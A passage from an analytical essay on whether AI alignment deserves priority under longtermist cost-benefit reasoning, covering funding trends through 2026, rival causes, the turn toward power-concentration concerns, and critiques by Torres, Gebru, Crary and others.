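4. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the test even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Assuming that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

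The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points. The argument for it is that if we imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

They also don't estimate the benefit of the AI measures separately. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the money goes on pandemics. On their most cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk over the decade by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that the same spending would lower the risk over a century by one in 10,000, so the AI measures would be worth their cost if about 15% of that reduction came in the first ten years.

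Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't make alignment the top priority. A government using that test should fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs, and work on pandemics and nuclear weapons also passes.

Shulman and Thornley consider this an advantage over the longtermist argument, which they say "overshoots". If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by present people for a tiny reduction in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters wouldn't accept this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by longtermism, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures reduce risk by less and less.

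They illustrate the second point with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a system for spotting new diseases in wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

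For longtermists, "almost as much" may still leave a great deal undone. If 10^24 lives are at stake, a remaining risk of 0.01 percentage points means an expected loss of 10^20 lives. Shulman and Thornley respond that longtermists should persuade their fellow citizens to pay for more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

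### Guesswork, bigger budgets and faster AI

Nobody has measured how much AI risk a billion dollars removes. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it would remove 1%. On their restricted estimate of the future population, bednets would do better only if that figure were more than 4,000 times too high, so it is a reasonable basis for preferring AI safety to bednets if future lives count. But it is a poor guide for ranking AI safety against other longtermist work, where the options may differ by only a factor of three.

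Funding for the field has also changed since they made that estimate. In 2021 they reported that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, was spending under $30 million a year on it. They called such neglect "crucial" to their argument. They weren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best longtermist projects.

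Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, whose *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a steep rise in the organization's spending on both. Adding up the entries for the thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a rough total for philanthropic funding, with some double counting.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
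| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| Thirteen AI safety funders (Manifund) | not given | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion expected |

These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. One grant from 2026, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than five times the foundation's annual spending on AI risk when Greaves and MacAskill wrote.

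Coefficient Giving no longer favours global health over AI safety. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for the charities GiveWell recommends, less than a fifth of what it expects to spend on AI safety. Some smaller funders favour AI even more strongly. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund put 86% of its 2025 funding into AI and 7% into biosecurity.

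The next dollar probably does less good than it did in 2021. In one common model, each doubling of spending brings the same extra benefit, so the value of another dollar halves every time spending doubles. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. If spending is now about $1.85 billion, the next dollar does roughly an eighteenth as much good. On the restricted estimate, $100 then saves about five lives instead of 100, still 200 times as many as bednets would save. But for someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk at 5%, the figure falls from 0.4 lives to about 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets would save.

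That adjustment is crude. Researchers now have far more capable systems to study, so a dollar may buy better research than it did. Money may also be the wrong measure, since Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A skilled person choosing a career could therefore have more reason to pick AI safety than a donor choosing a charity does.

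Some safety work may also bring AGI closer. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, which companies then used to build popular chatbots. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, safety work that averts 1% of catastrophes lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, that work would cancel its own benefit by bringing AGI forward by just 18 days. The danger is greatest for research that makes AI more useful to customers, and smaller for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities or drafting regulations.

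### Rival longtermist causes

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney ask whether a project does more good than the best near-term work, and separately whether it is the best longtermist option available. The comparison with bednets answers only the first question. Answering the second requires comparing alignment with several other ways of improving the far future.

Some of these reduce existential risk indirectly. Avoiding war between great powers would lower the risk from nuclear weapons, and better forecasting could give governments earlier warning of many dangers. Greaves and Tarsney think parts of this work are promising. But governments and large charities already spend heavily on goals such as education, which makes it hard for one more donor to achieve much.

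Donors could also invest their money and leave it for later altruists to spend, a strategy known as patient philanthropy. At a 5% real return, $100 grows to about $13,000 in a century. Governments might confiscate the fund, or its future managers might waste it, but Greaves and Tarsney find it very plausible that more long-term saving would be an improvement at present. The strategy looks much worse if AGI will soon determine who controls the future, because most of the money would be spent after that had happened.

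They are less convinced by faster economic growth. Beyond a certain point, extra wealth seems to add little to wellbeing, so faster growth might only bring humanity to the same level of wellbeing sooner. Faster growth could also hasten AGI, which would raise the risk if the values of governments and companies are improving and need more time. Lasting effects are more plausible for faster space settlement, since distant galaxies move out of reach every year. However, Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed applies here too.

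Efforts to improve moral values and political institutions are harder to assess. Greaves and Tarsney point out that huge numbers of talented people have tried to change these for thousands of years, in competing directions, and that no clear mechanism makes the improvements last. AGI could supply such a mechanism by locking values in. The estimates for alignment and for these efforts are too imprecise to show that alignment should take priority over all of them.

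### The next dollar and all of humanity's effort

Alignment could be the best use of the next billion dollars without deserving a large share of the world's resources. Similarly, a household whose smoke alarm has a dead battery should probably buy a new battery before anything else, but it shouldn't spend much of its income on batteries.

Greaves and Tarsney draw this distinction with two versions of longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from new technology. Expansive longtermism also holds that many different kinds of project could greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every choice people face. It adds that both claims would remain true for decades even if more than half of world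 GDP went to longtermist causes.

Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for longtermism supports only the minimal version. That case applies to people who are free to move resources to AI safety, and most people making most decisions are not. If a transport minister tried to give the bus budget to alignment researchers, other officials or the courts would soon stop it. Choosing breakfast has even less to do with AGI, although a supporter of the expansive view could reply that a cheaper breakfast leaves more money to donate. Greaves and Tarsney find that reply suggestive but inconclusive.

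How much the world should spend depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. In an illustrative model, they suppose that it spends 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that each doubling of spending brings the same extra benefit. The alternative use of money is consumption, which follows the same rule. If another dollar on risk does R times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year, their assumptions imply that the best share of GDP to spend on risk is

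R / (R + 4,000)

Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take about 4% of world GDP, which is 4,000 times the 0.001% now spent on risk reduction.

| Value of another dollar on risk, compared with one for the very poor (R) | Best share of GDP to spend on risk | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 4,000 | 50% | $6,250 |
| 10,000 | 71% | $3,570 |

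Greaves and Tarsney say some longtermists would put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. Both groups agree about where the next dollar should go but disagree enormously about total spending. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate implies a ratio of 4,000 when compared with bednets, and that ratio would correspond to spending half of the world's income.

The formula isn't a good reason to spend that much. There is some reason to expect returns of this kind over a middle range of spending, but none of the evidence comes from a world that devotes half its output to preventing catastrophes. The benefits in the model also grow without limit, although risk can't fall below zero. If a few well-funded research programmes could solve most of the alignment problem, the best level of total spending would be far lower than the formula implies.

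Even a very large budget needn't ruin life for people today. Greaves and Tarsney imagine one world in which most people work on asteroid defence, AGI safety or counterterrorism, and live on rice and beans because healthcare and entertainment don't reduce existential risk. In another, specialised safety work soon runs out of good opportunities, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They consider the first world somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. In the second, much of the spending longtermists recommend would look like ordinary good policy.

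### The turn towards power concentration

Some longtermists no longer rank alignment first, even for the next dollar of funding. Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that people who had long worried about human extinction were starting to worry about extreme power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else. Technical alignment alone wouldn't prevent this.

She gives three reasons for the shift. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected, which makes alignment look more promising. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to see what AI could give them, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. The political situation in the United States also looks worse than longtermists had hoped, because the federal government opposes safety legislation and shows less respect for the separation of powers.

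Hutchinson doubts that these reasons justify the whole change. Extinction is clearly lasting, whereas the effects of most political events fade within decades. AGI could make them last longer, but it would also bring much new technology, and new technology has often upset the balance of power. She also suspects that the change has social causes. For example, power struggles at OpenAI made the danger vivid, and many people outside the movement find power concentration easier to believe in than extinction. She now gives such risks somewhat more weight than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the mood around her.

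MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction, because AI would still settle other star systems in nearly every takeover scenario. He sees a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will permanently stop life from Earth from spreading into space. He sees a more than 50% chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, though he gives a lower figure for predictable effects. On this view, alignment and power concentration both concern who will guide the future, and neither has a special claim to priority.

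He also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Participants were asked which area should get a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative.

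The wording of the question matters as much as the sample size, because respondents were ranking uses of one more person. MacAskill estimates that these communities put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into power concentration. If each doubling of effort makes the same progress on either problem, another person would do more good working on power concentration even if it were only a fifth as important as alignment. The ranking would reverse once enough people had moved to power concentration.

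## Political and social objections

Longtermists who disagree about whether aligning AI or preventing power concentration should come first still decide in the same way, by estimating how much good each option would do and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Other critics reject this method. They think the argument for putting aligned AGI first is dangerous, leaves out injustice, or is convenient for its funders.

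These critics often conflate three claims: that the argument is unsound, that people who believe it will do harm, and that rich donors like it for bad reasons. The third claim has little bearing on whether alignment should come first, because a donor can have selfish reasons for liking a sound argument. But longtermists judge actions by their consequences, so they have to count any harm that comes from spreading the argument.

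### Utopia as an excuse for harm

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher and former longtermist Émile Torres attacks the argument. Torres reads the "potential" that longtermists want to protect as a particular utopia, in which a superior species replaces humanity, settles the universe and fills it with digital people. Friendly superintelligence is supposed to make this possible. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, as saying that if people get AI right, the other risks become much more manageable.

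Torres worries about what longtermists would do to secure such a large future population. Suppose one button would save a million people alive today, and another would raise the chance that 10^14 future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point, which also amounts to a million expected lives. Someone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's calculation would have no reason to prefer either button. Torres thinks that such calculations give people a "moral excuse" to play down atrocities.

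In *Against longtermism*, Torres borrows a more violent example from Haggstrom. The CIA tells the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Killing everyone in Germany to stop him would end about 84 million lives. If 10^24 future lives are at stake, the expected loss from the weapon is 10^18 lives, about 12 billion times as many.

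Longtermists can reply that killing innocent people is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill's main thesis concerns which options are best. Their claim about what people ought to do covers only choices, such as where to donate, that involve no serious moral constraints of this kind. MacAskill also says in *What We Owe the Future* that doing harm is plausibly wrong even for the sake of the best outcome.

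The reply works only if the constraint holds however many people the attack would save. Many philosophers think that constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose that killing one innocent person is wrong unless it saves a million others. To justify killing 84 million Germans, the president would then have to save 84 trillion people, and the calculation puts the number far higher. To rule out the attack, a longtermist needs an absolute constraint or a general reason to distrust tiny chances of enormous benefits. The risk that a nuclear attack might start a wider war also counts against it, but that objection rests on the danger to future people and gives little weight to the Germans who would be killed.

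Constraints on killing also don't prohibit neglect. A foundation that moves its money from famine relief to alignment research kills nobody, though people may die who would otherwise have lived. Torres's charge is stronger here, since Bostrom described even the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

However, Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. The essay includes his line about making existential risk priority number one, two, three and four, but omits that he was describing what follows for standard utilitarians. It also quotes his remark that a collapse of civilisation would be "a small misstep for mankind", but not his next sentence, which suggests viewing both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres has replied that the essay criticises the view Bostrom sets out, whoever holds it. That reply is a good defence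 of the essay's criticism of the arithmetic, but a poor defence of any prediction about how actual longtermists will behave.

Farsight reports that some scholars fear longtermism could be as dangerous as some of history's most destructive ideologies, but the evidence for this is thin, and nobody has yet committed an atrocity in its name. The closest case is that of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, funded longtermist projects until it collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Many people commit fraud without holding longtermist ideas, so his case alone can't show whether those ideas encouraged his crime.

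### The TESCREAL family

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the drive to build AGI to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They call the group TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes transhumanism, the project of using technology to radically enhance human beings, as the backbone of the group. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect a runaway increase in machine intelligence, cosmists want to re-engineer the universe, and rationalists try to reason better. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym because they kept having to explain how one person, such as Bostrom, belonged to several of these movements.

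Gebru and Torres's central claim is that the racism, sexism and ableism of eugenics remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Some of them, including the biologist Julian Huxley, then proposed that humanity should transcend itself. From the 1980s, transhumanists took up this goal and looked to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI to achieve it. Gebru and Torres say the systems built by the AGI movement harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can develop safety protocols for.

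An idea's origins don't show that it is false. Eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, and researchers still use correlation coefficients. The connection to eugenics does give readers a reason to check whose lives a longtermist calculation ranks above others and which traits it treats as improvements.

Ozy Brennan objects in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as if they believed all the rest. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, likewise notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to AGI. Torres concedes that the group contains both accelerationists and "doomers", who share a vision of the future but disagree about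 how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This disagreement matters a great deal for AI policy, because accelerationists want to speed up AGI development while doomers want to stop it.

The case for alignment also depends less on utopia than Torres suggests. Even without space settlement or digital people, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets by Greaves and MacAskill's figures. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, doubts that large numbers of people could live on Mars or that minds could run on computers. If he is right, the biggest population estimates are too high, but an Earthbound future of 10^14 lives is still possible. Becker also attacks the motives of tech billionaires, who he thinks are attracted to endless growth and immortality because these promise freedom from every limit. This criticism is a reason to expect less from a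 future in which such people control obedient AI, and so to lower V_A, but it doesn't affect the number of future lives.

Torres's objection to what longtermists count as success is stronger. In an interview with Jacobin (2025), they accuse many Silicon Valley leaders of "human extinctionist preferences" because these leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Greaves expresses no such wish, but she does say that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* needn't be a catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign less than a tenth of the possible value to a utopia that most people would be delighted to live in. A reader who finds these judgements repellent disagrees with longtermists about value, and that disagreement doesn't depend on a theory about eugenics.

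### Crary on injustice and rich donors

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to the way of assessing wellbeing that longtermist calculations rely on. Longtermists try to assess wellbeing from no particular standpoint, so that they can add it up across countries, species and centuries. Crary argues that this method can't recognise injustice, because understanding what is wrong with the treatment of an oppressed group requires knowing how that treatment came about and which institutions keep it going. She concludes that the question of whether adding happy people makes the world better is empty, and that the calculations based on it fail.

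A passage in Beckstead's 2013 dissertation illustrates Crary's concern. He suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally favour worse-off countries. Crary answers that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. If effects on the far future decide everything and rich countries have larger ones, his original conclusion follows. This reasoning also leaves out colonialism's role in making other countries poor.

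However, Crary goes too far in calling the sums empty. A health minister with one budget and two diseases must compare patient numbers, and Crary relies on numbers herself when she condemns longtermists for treating the deaths of billions from climate change as a lesser concern. Her argument better supports the view that a total can leave out serious wrongs. For example, a future full of willing servants could have high total wellbeing and still be unjust.

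Crary also objects to the argument's effects. MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements as responses to climate change, but she says neither seriously considers changing the economic system behind it. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary calls this empty rhetoric because he goes on to recommend donations to effective charities.

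In her view, rich donors like longtermism because it doesn't challenge the sources of their wealth and casts them as saviours. FTX's charitable fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to another group that he advises. These gifts don't make his arguments worse, but they give outsiders a reason to ask which conclusions would have made a researcher lose their grant.

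The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, wants to keep the concern for future people but drop the emphasis on extinction. He argues that if this is a uniquely important time, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else. If it isn't, the help will still have done good. Crary rejects this too, because Singer keeps the method she objects to. Longtermists object instead that his comparison is a large empirical claim, which anyone who thinks alignment research can lower the risk of an AI takeover will deny.

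### Who decides what to worry about

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, accepts that AI poses long-term risks, but its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) objects to how longtermists reason about them. Its main charge is technological determinism, in which people begin by supposing that AGI might arrive and end up treating its arrival as fixed, leaving only the question of how to align it. They stop asking whether the public wants such systems and who should be allowed to build them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that companies present AGI as the next big step with little proof.

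This is a fairly weak criticism of forecasts. The longtermist argument needs only a modest chance of AGI, and people who expect AGI soon cite trends as evidence, though those trends could be misleading. By 2026, Amodei was also reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which makes AGI harder to dismiss as pure speculation.

The charge is much stronger when it concerns politics. Suppose that alignment research would lower the risk of a takeover from 10% to 9%, while a treaty against building AGI would lower it to 5% if it held. If the treaty has a 20% chance of holding, it also lowers the expected risk by one percentage point. An author who sets that chance at zero without argument is assuming that alignment comes first. Many longtermists don't make this assumption, including Lifland, who favours a long slowdown.

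Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of false precision, because probabilities of AI catastrophe come from expert opinion, not observed frequencies. They suspect that the calculations favour dangers with short causal chains, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Their example of a longer chain starts with human rights violations, which could weaken democracy and prevent countries from cooperating to stop a catastrophe. They consider this path about as plausible as misalignment but much harder to model. Longtermists' recent interest in power concentration has partly filled this gap in their attention to political risks.

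Critics also argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, is a counterexample, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk at the time, asked in *Democratising Risk* (2021) who should make decisions about it. They described the field's dominant outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few people hold all three views. But if an existential catastrophe is a loss of humanity's potential, whoever defines that potential also decides what counts as a catastrophe for everyone else. A world that stayed healthy, peaceful and human forever could count as one under this approach, which would surprise most people. Cremer and Kemp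 wanted researchers to consider a wider range of values and the public to have more say in how much risk to accept.

Their objection doesn't show that AI is safe, or that a majority would judge the risk correctly. Future people can't vote, so democracies may neglect them. But neither expertise in machine learning nor wealth gives anyone special authority over what a good future is or which risks to impose on others, and no electorate chose the philanthropists who fund AI safety. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what citizens are willing to pay to reduce catastrophic risk, which would answer part of this complaint without abandoning the work.

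### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, about AI's benefits, or nothing. The table shows how the items about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

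| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 below them remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly misses that threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever items they had read.

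*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also suggests that talk of extinction does little to distract the public. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children did best.

But neither study measured money or politicians' time, where crowding out is more likely. A foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, and Coefficient Giving now puts far more into AI safety than into GiveWell's charities. Ranking causes is meant to move money in this way, so Torres and Crary are right that the argument can deprive poor people of help they would otherwise have received. It is less clear that victims of present AI systems lose help, because donors who gave up on AI safety might fund bednets rather than research on biased algorithms.

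Loi and colleagues point to a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that longtermist funders gained access to Congress, but it doesn't show which other subjects received less attention as a result.

### Whether the argument helped start the race

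Gebru and Torres think these ideas also helped create the companies now racing to build AGI. If so, people who warned about the danger helped bring it about. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the people involved.

In 2002, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, told donors that creating smarter-than-human AI was the most effective way to do good with their money. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes these appeals and argues that transhumanists later stressed safety to make the same technologies respectable. A 2002 strategy paper by the transhumanist James Hughes did advise them to embrace safety and fairness. But Yudkowsky may simply have changed his mind. Torres says Yudkowsky grew more anxious about superintelligence in the early 2000s, and in 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for AI developers to shut everything down, which is hard to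 reconcile with trying to promote AI.

Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit for the race to build AGI. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so the post is weak evidence on its own. His May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in their legal dispute, is more revealing. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December.

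Funders have reasoned similarly. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the next. Gebru says Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, though most of this was investment by people linked to the movement rather than charity.

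These statements show that worry about AGI brought founders and money into the field, but they are much weaker evidence that longtermism did. The Singularity Institute promised solutions to cancer, AIDS and hunger, which would have helped people alive at the time. Altman's email is about Google, and anyone who feared for their own life could have written it. Musk did call MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", but that was in 2022, almost seven years after OpenAI began.

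Ordinary commercial motives might have produced the AI race anyway. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres accepts that capitalism is "a big part of the equation". Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and had the money and researchers to continue alone. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to Torres, argues that a few million dollars from a couple of billionaires proves little about influence. That was reasonable for the gifts Torres had listed, but it doesn't cover the much larger investments in Anthropic.

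Even a small effect on timing would be expensive by longtermists' own standards. If a year's preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and $1 billion of safety work lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, making up for one lost year would take about $20 billion, roughly eleven times the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026.

The founders could answer that a race led by people who feared AGI was better than one led by people who didn't. Amodei's call for a slowdown gives this some support, since a company that had never worried about alignment would have been less likely to make it. But Altman started OpenAI because he believed someone would build AGI regardless, and each new company that acts on this reasoning makes the prediction more likely to come true. A funder who backs a careful AI company today because its rivals are careless is making the same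 bet Open Philanthropy made in 2017.
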